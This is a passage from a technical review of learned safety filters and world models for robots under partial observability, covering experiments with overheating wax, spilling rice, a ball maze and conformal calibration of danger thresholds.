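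The bound is loose for short windows. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.5, the first term is about 39 × LC for a window of 8 steps and falls below LC only at 14 steps. The assumption about older observations also fails in cases such as a gas leak that the agent smelled an hour ago. The bound applies to an idealised gated value, and a separate result shows only that this value probably lies between Q⁻ and Q⁺. That result assumes that the critics' errors are independent, which is doubtful for networks trained on the same data. Neither result limits the number of violations.

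The first tests used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller received a glucose reading and chose an insulin dose, without knowing when the patient had eaten or how much insulin from previous doses had yet to take effect. It trained on each patient for a simulated month, and the tests covered the next 14 days. The table shows the share of time that glucose was in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL), too low or too high. PID is a conventional feedback controller, and PPO is a standard learning algorithm without a safety mechanism.

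| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: too low | Adults: too high | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: too low | Adolescents: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20.4% |
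| Belief-based planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 33.1% |

The risk-gated controller kept glucose in range longest for both adults and adolescents. It took 144 seconds for adults and 136 for adolescents, compared with 1,351 and 1,346 for the belief-based planner. But the theory behind the method defines a violation as low glucose, and adults spent almost twice as long with low glucose with the risk-gated controller as with PPO. The differences in time in range are also small compared with the variation in the results. The risk-gated controller's standard deviations were 12 percentage points or more on ten simulated patients.

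The predicted risk had a correlation of 0.998 with the risk calculated afterwards from the actual glucose response. But both use the same risk formula, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the formula predicts episodes of low glucose.

In Safety Gym, the method reduced PPO's average cost from 110 to 37 in PointGoal1 and from 278 to 106 in PointCircle1. Its reward was less than half PPO's in both tasks (5.4 compared with 11.4, and 10.9 compared with 25.2). It had the highest ratio of reward to cost among the eleven algorithms tested, but both costs were well above the limit of 25 that Hogewind and colleagues used. Only PCPO got below 25, in PointGoal1, and its average reward there was negative.

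Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, also work without a belief, comparing the current observation with remembered unsafe ones. They train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, using a contrastive loss. This loss pulls the lists for images with the same safety label together and pushes those for images with different labels apart. Here "unsafe" includes states that are one action away from a violation.

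In Doan and colleagues' method, the agent stores up to 100 encoded unsafe observations and measures the average distance from the current observation to a random sample of ten of them. If the distance is small, the agent checks its next action with a critic trained on related tasks, and may replace the action if the critic rates it below average. Some action is almost always below average, so checking in every state would also block harmless actions and slow exploration. They report better exploration than with the critic alone in three grid worlds with lava. The agent saw the whole grid in these tests, so they don't show whether the encoder can recognise a danger that is out of view.

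## When observations do not reveal the danger

A filter that predicts danger can use only what the agent has observed. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies robots whose observations leave out something the safety label depends on. It distinguishes an estimation gap, where the observations don't show whether the current state is unsafe, from a prediction gap, where a violation is visible once it has happened but earlier observations don't show that it is coming.

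A robot that heats a pan and has only a colour camera faces an estimation gap, because colour images don't show temperature reliably. A robot that tilts an opaque bottle faces a prediction gap, because it can see spilled rice but can't see beforehand whether the bottle contains any.

In the floor panel example, the designer knows that the panel may be weak, so the belief includes a probability that it is. A learned latent state, however, may leave out a quantity that the training data barely reveal. Kim and colleagues call the first case a known unknown and the second an unknown unknown.

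### Wax on a hotplate

In their first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from getting hotter than 72°C. A program labelled a state unsafe when the wax was brighter than the 72°C level in images from an infrared camera on the arm's wrist. Colour images gave only a rough clue, which was that some of the wax had often visibly melted by the time it reached 72°C.

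The researchers recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down by remote control. They trained one world model on the colour images alone and another on both kinds of image. They then trained a latent safety filter and its backup policy in each model. The task policy only held the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to take over and lift it.

The filter with infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. It took over from the task policy, but its backup policy usually left the pan where it was.

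A test of the world models' predictions suggests why. Kim and colleagues gave each model three steps of a recorded run and had it predict the next 16 from the robot's actions alone. The colour-only model predicted a violation where there was none in 14.9% of samples, compared with 0.4% for the other model. In one run, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat even though the robot was lifting the pan. If the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as waiting, its predictions give the backup policy no basis for choosing to lift.

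In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle started in a hot zone and had to leave before it overheated. Colour images showed the damage only after the vehicle had left the zone. The policy trained on colour images alone stopped inside the zone, where the damage never became visible, while the policy that also had infrared images drove out in time. The training labels were correct even inside the zone because they came from the vehicle's true heat, but the colour-only model still could not distinguish hot states from cool ones.

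### Rice in an opaque bottle

The second experiment used a bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The label was "unsafe" if more than five spilled grains were visible. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle. They again trained two world models, one on colour images and one that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

Here the shield simulated each proposed sequence of 16 actions and recorded the highest predicted probability of a spill. The researchers trained a task policy to spill the rice and first let it act unchecked, to compare the predictions with what happened. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once.

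Missing information may not fully explain these low predictions. Half the bottles in the training data were empty, so an agent that can't see into the bottle should estimate the risk at around 50% once the bottle has tilted far enough for rice to fall out. Uncertainty about the exact moment of the spill would lower this estimate, but the colour-only model's predictions were probably still too low.

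When Kim and colleagues tested predictions on recorded runs, the overall scores barely showed the benefit of touch. The F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, was 0.988 for the colour-only model and 0.991 for the model with touch. The two models disagreed on only about 1% of samples, but the model with touch was right on three quarters of those.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

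Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps that designers can run before they deploy a filter. It estimates the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before the observation. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives a score between 0, when the observation carries no information about the label, and 1, when it determines the label completely.

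For the floor panel, let Y be whether the panel is weak. With a 10% chance of weakness, H(Y) is 0.469 bits. A "sound" reading lowers the uncertainty to 0.179 bits, while a "weak" reading raises it to 0.890 bits because the two possibilities are then closer to even. The average uncertainty after one reading is 0.74 × 0.179 + 0.26 × 0.890 = 0.364 bits. The sensor provides 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits, and its score is 0.22.

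Accuracy gives a very different impression, because always guessing "sound" is right 90% of the time without the sensor. Using the sensor doesn't improve on this, since a panel is still more likely to be sound than weak after a "weak" reading. A predictor can therefore be 90% accurate without helping the agent identify which panels to avoid.

Nobody can calculate H(Y | X) exactly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues use a lower bound:

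I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) + E[log Q(Y | X)],

where Q(Y | X) is the probability that some trained predictor gives to the correct label. Their predictor is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they train on the output of the world model's encoder. They use separate runs to train the probe, to correct its confidence and to measure the result.

| Task and input | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
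|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

In the wax task, colour images predict safety almost as accurately as infrared ones, but their information scores are very different. Accuracy is misleading here because only about 10% of the samples in the prediction test were unsafe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have been about 90% accurate.

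Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe examples, also reveals the problem. Kim and colleagues point out that the information score differs more between the two cameras, but guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. If balanced accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0, the two cameras score about 0.25 and 0.97, a difference at least as clear as the one in the information score.

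The information score doesn't measure how well observations help predict danger. In the rice task, colour images score 0.962 because the label is defined by visible grains, but they don't show whether a spill is about to happen. Touch scores only 0.221 on its own, yet it greatly improves the predictions. Designers also need to test how well the model predicts later labels and look closely at the moments just before a violation.

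A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. The linear probe may fail to extract it, or the information may be spread over several observations. For example, a colour video of the wax also records how long the pan has been on the hotplate.

### Missing from the image or lost by the encoder

The probe reads the encoder's output rather than the image, so a low score can also mean that the encoder discarded information the camera captured. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) separates this case from the one where the observation lacks the information. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state. A second encoder can therefore recover information the first one discarded, but only if it was in the observation.

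Researchers demonstrated the recoverable case with a simulated ball in a maze. The encoder received camera images that showed a block in the ball's path. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. A filter based on the world model's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair. A filter with a second encoder, trained only on safety labels, classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

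This distinction also limits what the theory behind AMBS guarantees. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for hidden states assumes that the latent state keeps everything the history reveals about the hidden state. An encoder that drops a visible block breaks this assumption. But a latent state can satisfy it and still not show whether the bottle is full, because the history doesn't show it either. If the history leaves a 50% chance that the bottle is full, the best possible latent state records 50%. A shield with a 10% risk limit would then block pouring from any bottle, including the empty ones.

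### Training with an extra sensor

The obvious remedy for an estimation gap is to give the robot the missing sensor. If that is impractical, designers can use the sensor only during training. Researchers use the term "privileged information" for information that is available during training but not during deployment. One example is a safety label that the agent never receives as an input.

Kim and colleagues trained a third world model for the wax task. Its encoder received only colour images, but the model was trained to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. This pushed it to pick up any visible sign of temperature and to predict how the robot's actions would change the temperature. The table compares the three filters over 20 trials each. Infrared brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the safety limit is 0.75.

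| World model | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour input, trained to reconstruct infrared | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Colour and infrared input | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The extra training restored lifting completely. However, the filter took over earlier than the one with an infrared camera, at an average brightness corresponding to about 67°C rather than 71°C, and at much less consistent temperatures. Kim and colleagues conclude that the backup policy had learned how to intervene, but the filter still could not detect when intervention was needed.

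The other measurements support this. As expected, the information score of the colour images stayed low, at 0.15, because training cannot add information to an image. The F1 score for predicted safety rose from 0.899 to 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model with infrared input.

*Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation, though it did not study this task. It analyses an earlier algorithm that also trains an encoder on ordinary observations to reconstruct privileged information. If the observations contain no information about what is being reconstructed, the model learns only its average. For the wax, the average infrared image presumably shows lower temperatures after the robot lifts the pan than if it leaves it on the hotplate. The model can learn from this that lifting helps, but not how hot a particular pan is. If pans that look the same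 are at 62°C half the time and 78°C the other half, the average is 70°C, which looks safe.

Lambrechts and colleagues improve on the earlier algorithm by adding a second encoder, which receives the privileged information during training. The ordinary encoder learns to produce similar latent states from the observations alone, so the second encoder is not needed after training. The new algorithm matched or beat earlier ones in learning speed and final performance on several sets of tasks, but the tests measured reward, not safety violations. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) uses a simpler form of privileged training for robots with cameras. Its world model reconstructs the true state instead of the image, which gives the encoder a stronger training signal.

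*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies privileged information directly to safe reinforcement learning. It trains one world model on the agent's observations and another on the true state, and aligns the first model's latent states with ones that also include the privileged information. The reward and cost critics also receive privileged information, while the policy receives only the agent's observations. After training, the agent keeps only the policy and the world model trained on observations. Huang and colleagues report better safety and reward than existing safe learning methods on two sets of robot tasks, and a 136% improvement in performance with 28% more training time.

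They also argue that agents trained without privileged information underestimate risk. Their theorem is that the best value achievable by an agent that sees the state is at least as high as the best achievable from a belief. This makes sense for rewards, because seeing the state can only help. They apply the same inequality to costs, but an agent that sees the state can also avoid more costs. In the tiger problem, it would never open the tiger's door, so its expected cost would underestimate that of an agent that has to guess. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their claim about risk, although the experiments suggest that privileged information is useful in training.

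### Calibrating the threshold

For the prediction gap in the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and adjusted the shield's threshold. They used conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from examples with known outcomes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the task policy spill a filled bottle n = 50 times. For each spill, record p, the highest spill probability that the model predicted for the actions that caused it.
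2. Convert each p to a score, s = 1 − p, which is high when the model underestimated the danger.
3. Choose the share of spills that the shield may miss, here α = 0.12. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈51 × 0.88⌉ = 45. Call it q.
4. Set the threshold to ε = 1 − q. This is the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities.
5. In use, allow an action sequence only if its highest predicted spill probability is below ε. Otherwise, stop the arm.

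The guarantee assumes that a new spill is exchangeable with the 50 recorded ones, meaning that all orderings of the 51 spills are equally likely. The new spill's predicted probability is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The shield misses the spill only if this prediction is among the six lowest, which happens with probability 6/51, or 11.8%.

The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. The colour-only model had assigned such low probabilities to some real spills that its shield had to stop the arm at a predicted risk of 2%.

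| Bottle | Colour-only shield allowed the pour | Shield with touch allowed the pour |
|---|---|---|
| Filled (50 trials) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (50 trials) | 18% | 60% |

Both shields let 14% of filled bottles spill, close to the 12% target, but they differed on empty bottles, which are safe to tilt. The colour-only shield prevented most spills by blocking most pours. It allowed almost the same share of pours whether the bottle was filled or empty, as one would expect if the images don't show which it is.

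The 12% limit applies to the share of spills that the shield misses, not the share of permitted pours that end in a spill. If every bottle were full, every pour that the shield allowed could still spill. As Mootz and colleagues note, the limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 50 examples, the true rate for a given threshold commonly differs from the target by four or five percentage points.

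A filter can also meet its average error target while missing one kind of danger. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters to accept 2% of unsafe actions. The filter whose latent state no longer represented the block accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. It met its overall target because most accidents in the maze involved walls. Designers who care about a particular danger need to know about it in advance and calibrate on examples of it.

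The guarantee also fails if the new cases differ from the old ones. A different task policy, a heavier bottle or another kind of grain could change how the predictions relate to real spills, and the robot would need new calibration data.

### World models that imagine wrongly

A world model can also make mistakes when the observations contain all the necessary information. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, study predictions that look realistic but differ from what would really happen. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and found that such errors cluster in situations rare in the training data. In one kind of error, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a different maze. A shield that relied on this reconstruction would check for collisions with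 the wrong walls.

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that require no labels, and all three correlated with the actual prediction error at about 0.80 in absolute value. One signal decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent state has changed. Hansen and Wang also used this signal to decide what new data to collect. With 50 new runs per task, performance on unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 when the data came from expert policies or human players.

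More data of the same kind can't close an estimation gap. For example, a thousand more colour images of wax would not reveal its temperature any better. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings extend to real robots with noisy sensors and partial observability. *MEND* (2026) corrects predictions without retraining the world model. It detects a faulty prediction, then repairs only the parts of the latent state that are wrong, which works because a few parts account for much of the error.

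Another common warning signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that predict the same thing. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that this signal can fail in Dreamer-type models, using 50-step simulations on four control tasks with five training runs per task. During the simulations, the latent states drifted towards situations familiar from training, even when the real system would not have gone there. The networks made similar predictions in these situations, so disagreement stayed low or fell while the true error grew. The models also overestimated rewards. The paper did not test safety, but the same drift could make a shield too optimistic if most familiar situations are safe.

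Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the model's prediction error directly by comparing each predicted latent state with the one computed after the new observation arrives. Their filter uses recent differences to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius. This makes it more conservative after bad predictions than after good ones.

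In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A filter based on ensemble disagreement detected nothing unusual and the car crashed, but Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away in time. They also compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the next best one.

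Their guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not the number of violations. With the settings from their robot simulation, the limit is 47% of steps in a 100-step run, with 95% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts changing the robot's behaviour.

The filter can correct only for errors that show up in later observations. If the floor is slippery, the car soon ends up somewhere the model did not predict. But if the wax looks the same at 65°C and 75°C, a colour-only model's predictions can match every new image while the wax overheats.

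## How many safe actions a learned filter must refuse

A filter can meet any limit on missed hazards by refusing every action. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) make the same point about driver alerts. A system that always warns misses no dangers, but drivers can't use it. When Luo and colleagues calibrated a less accurate danger score, missed dangers stayed within the limit but false alarms increased.

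Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, found the same with images. They used 30 flights that a person had stopped as unsafe to build a warning system for a camera-guided quadcopter, and compared four ways of turning images into lists of numbers. All four kept missed failures within the limit. Two simple statistical methods gave fewer false alarms than either a neural network trained on the same flights or a large pretrained model. The calibrated shields for the rice bottle showed the same pattern.

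### States that share a latent state

An encoder can map many environment states to the same latent state z. The set of these states is called the fiber of z:

Φ⁻¹(z) = {s : Φ(s) = z},

where Φ(s) is the latent state that the encoder produces from an observation of s. A filter that uses only the latent state and the proposed action must make the same decision for every state in a fiber.

In the ball maze described earlier, for example, a scene with a block in the ball's path can share a fiber with one where the path is clear. The filter must then either allow a collision or refuse a harmless move, however good its classifier is.

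Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, published in October, measure how much safety can vary within a fiber. Let h(s) be a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states, and choose a reference state s_z in each fiber. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest value of

h(s_z) − h(s)

over all states s in the fiber that the system can reach. If a filter's safety estimate φ(z) is never higher than the reference state's margin, the true margin is at least φ(z) − D(z). In one of their examples, the estimate is 0.5 and a hidden quantity can lower the true margin by 0.4, so only 0.1 is guaranteed. Designers need a further allowance for errors in the latent dynamics, which Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already studied.

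Sometimes no fixed margin is large enough. One example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres either way, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In one simulated run the cart started at rest in the centre, and in another it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The carts left opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. The latent states and actions were identical throughout, so no monitor that uses only these could tell the runs apart. The defect is infinite here because the cart's hidden position can drift without limit. If a hidden quantity settles by itself, the defect can be finite and a fixed margin can cover it.

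The researchers also trained 30 pairs of small encoders on the full state of the cart and pole. One encoder in each pair had an extra training objective that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. With the extra objective, 29 of 30 encoders left some region where the estimated bound would imply safety, compared with none of the 29 usable encoders without it. This difference could not be seen in the error of the latent dynamics. But 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the defect is a better guide to what designers can prove than to how the system usually behaves.

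### The overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a graded margin. With binary labels, the defect reaches its maximum if any fiber contains both a safe case and a hazard, so it can't be used to rank encoders. In November, Mootz and colleagues proposed a measure that needs only recorded transitions with safety labels. They label a transition a hazard if the action causes a violation or leaves the system in a state from which the backup policy can't prevent one.

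Two camera images almost never produce identical latent states, so the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

The overlap is the smallest fraction of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. That sum divided by the total number of safe transitions is the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

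For example, suppose one cell contains 80 safe transitions and another contains 20 safe transitions and 1 hazard. The filter must refuse the whole second cell, including 20 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.2.

The overlap depends on cell size. If smaller cells grouped the hazard with only 5 safe transitions, the overlap would fall to 0.05. It also depends on the amount of data, since one new hazard in the first cell would raise it to 1. Encoders can therefore be compared only on the same data and with equally fine cells. The overlap also ignores how common hazards are within a cell, so one hazard among a thousand safe transitions counts as much as five hundred hazards would.

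By contrast, Kim and colleagues' information score uses only the current label, not the next action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a stricter standard: two different states may never share a latent state. None of the three types of world model they tested, including DreamerV3, met the full standard, and models trained on images often estimated velocity poorly. A safety filter doesn't have to meet this standard, because states can share a latent state harmlessly if the same actions are safe in all of them.

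*From Points to Sets* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the current state by checking a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. In 4.1% of evaluations, the single estimate passed as safe but the set did not.

### What calibration guarantees

The filters that Mootz and colleagues tested with a planner use a classifier instead of cells. The classifier gives each pair of latent state and action a danger score, and the filter switches to the backup policy if the score reaches a threshold set by conformal calibration.

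Let C be the set of recoverable states. From these, the backup policy avoids every violation for a fixed number of steps and ends in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. If the system starts in C, the theorem states that

P(the system leaves C in the next step) ≤ δ,

where δ is the chosen limit on accepted hazards. The reason is that the backup policy keeps the system in C whenever the filter refuses an action. The system can leave C only if the filter accepts a hazard, and calibration limits the probability of that to δ.

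This guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a backup policy that works as assumed. Designers must fix the encoder and classifier before they see the calibration hazards, and new hazards must be exchangeable with the calibration hazards. There must be at least 1/δ − 1 calibration hazards, which is 49 for δ = 0.02. The experiments used 598 calibration hazards.

The guarantee also covers only one step. Suppose 17% of proposed actions are hazards, as in the recorded data, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one. Over 60 actions, the probability of at least one miss is about 18%.

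The same guarantee holds for any encoder and classifier, even badly trained ones. With a poor encoder, the filter meets the guarantee by refusing more safe actions.

### Three ways to use the labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in the ball maze. The first trains a classifier on the latent states of a finished world model. The second adds label prediction to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter.

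The training data came from random actions, each made up of five small pushes. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. In the planner tests, the same planner steered the ball towards a goal, and the ball braked whenever the filter refused an action.

The table also includes a run without a filter and a filter that received the full state from the simulator. It gives goals as a share of the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and contacts as a share of all 150. The filters had a limit of 2% on accepted hazards.

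| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Ended at a wall | Ended at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | – | 26% | – | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Classifier on a frozen world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15.3% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 11.6% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
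| Separate encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 2.9% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

All three designs accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. In 61% and 68% of episodes, the other two filters stopped the planner before it reached the goal or touched anything. That is probably why the planner had fewer wall contacts with them than with the separate encoder.

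The separate encoder's advantage depends on how strict the limit is. With a limit of 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the other two refused 67% and 64%. With a limit of 20%, all three refused about 4%.

The separate encoder, which was the best design, had the lowest overlap, even when the researchers used half or twice as many groups of latent states. The other two designs had overlaps too close to rank them reliably. The overlap also doesn't predict the refusal rate. A design with an overlap of 0.96 had a refusal rate of only 30%, because the trained classifier can separate cases within a cell and may miss a few hazards.

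Missing information explains only some of the refusals, and how easily a classifier can use its input evidently matters too. The full-state classifier had all the information it needed but refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. A classifier that received only the ball's position and velocity refused 56%, while the one on the frozen world model refused 30% even though its latent state had lost the information about the block.

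### What happened to the block

The frozen world model had lost almost all information about the block's position. When two paired scenes differed only in that position, their latent states were typically about 80,000 times closer together than those of hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter refused the action in both scenes in 484 of the 600 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116, so it accepted 19% of these hazards, despite its overall limit of 2%. Adding labels to the world model's training helped little. The resulting filter classified both scenes correctly in only 10% of pairs, far fewer than the filter with the separate encoder.

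The world model's training objective is a likely explanation. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) developed this type of model, which predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. They prove that it can predict perfectly while discarding information that a controller needs. To fix this, they also train the model to reconstruct the actions in a sequence from its first and last latent states. This raised one type of controller's success rate in a pole-balancing test from 0% to 100%.

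Mootz and colleagues show that, for linear systems, perfect reconstruction preserves every direction in which actions can move the state. The ball can't move the block, so this objective does little to make the encoder represent the block. A world model that reconstructs images, such as Dreamer, might represent it, but they did not test one.

### How far the comparison applies

Besides its use of labels, the separate encoder differed from the others in its network architecture and in producing 20 numbers instead of 192. It also learned to predict braking time, which gave it more information than a binary label would. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, derive a similar signal from labels alone by training a network to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state. They give this prediction to the policy rather than to a filter.

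The researchers trained each of the other two designs only once and tried only one weight for the safety labels when training the world model. A larger weight might have preserved more information about the block. In the planner test, the separate encoder used the classifier it had been trained with, which refused 19% of safe actions in the recorded data, rather than the 16% in the table.

Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on three simulated tasks, once frozen and once adjusted during the filter's training. Adjusting the encoders reduced violations in 16 of 18 cases. But when the task was driving among hazards, it also lowered the share of successful runs for five of the six encoders, in one case from 86% to 32%. Training an encoder for safety can therefore make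 a filter more cautious.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, so the 2% limit on the miss rate may not hold for the hazards a planner encounters. In the worst case, the miss rate rises by the total variation distance between the two hazard distributions, so a distance of 0.1 could raise it from 2% to 12%.

Feldman and colleagues tested such a change by varying how often their quadcopter started on each side of a room. The miss rate stayed close to its 5% target when the calibration data included failures from both sides. If the data lacked failures from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as flights starting on that side became more common.

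*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter during use. If the filter has overestimated safety often enough recently, it switches to the backup policy. This can compensate for a planner that behaves differently from the calibration data, but it limits errors only on average over a long run. The filter also can't distinguish two states that share a latent state, so making it more cautious would mean refusing safe actions along with hazardous ones.
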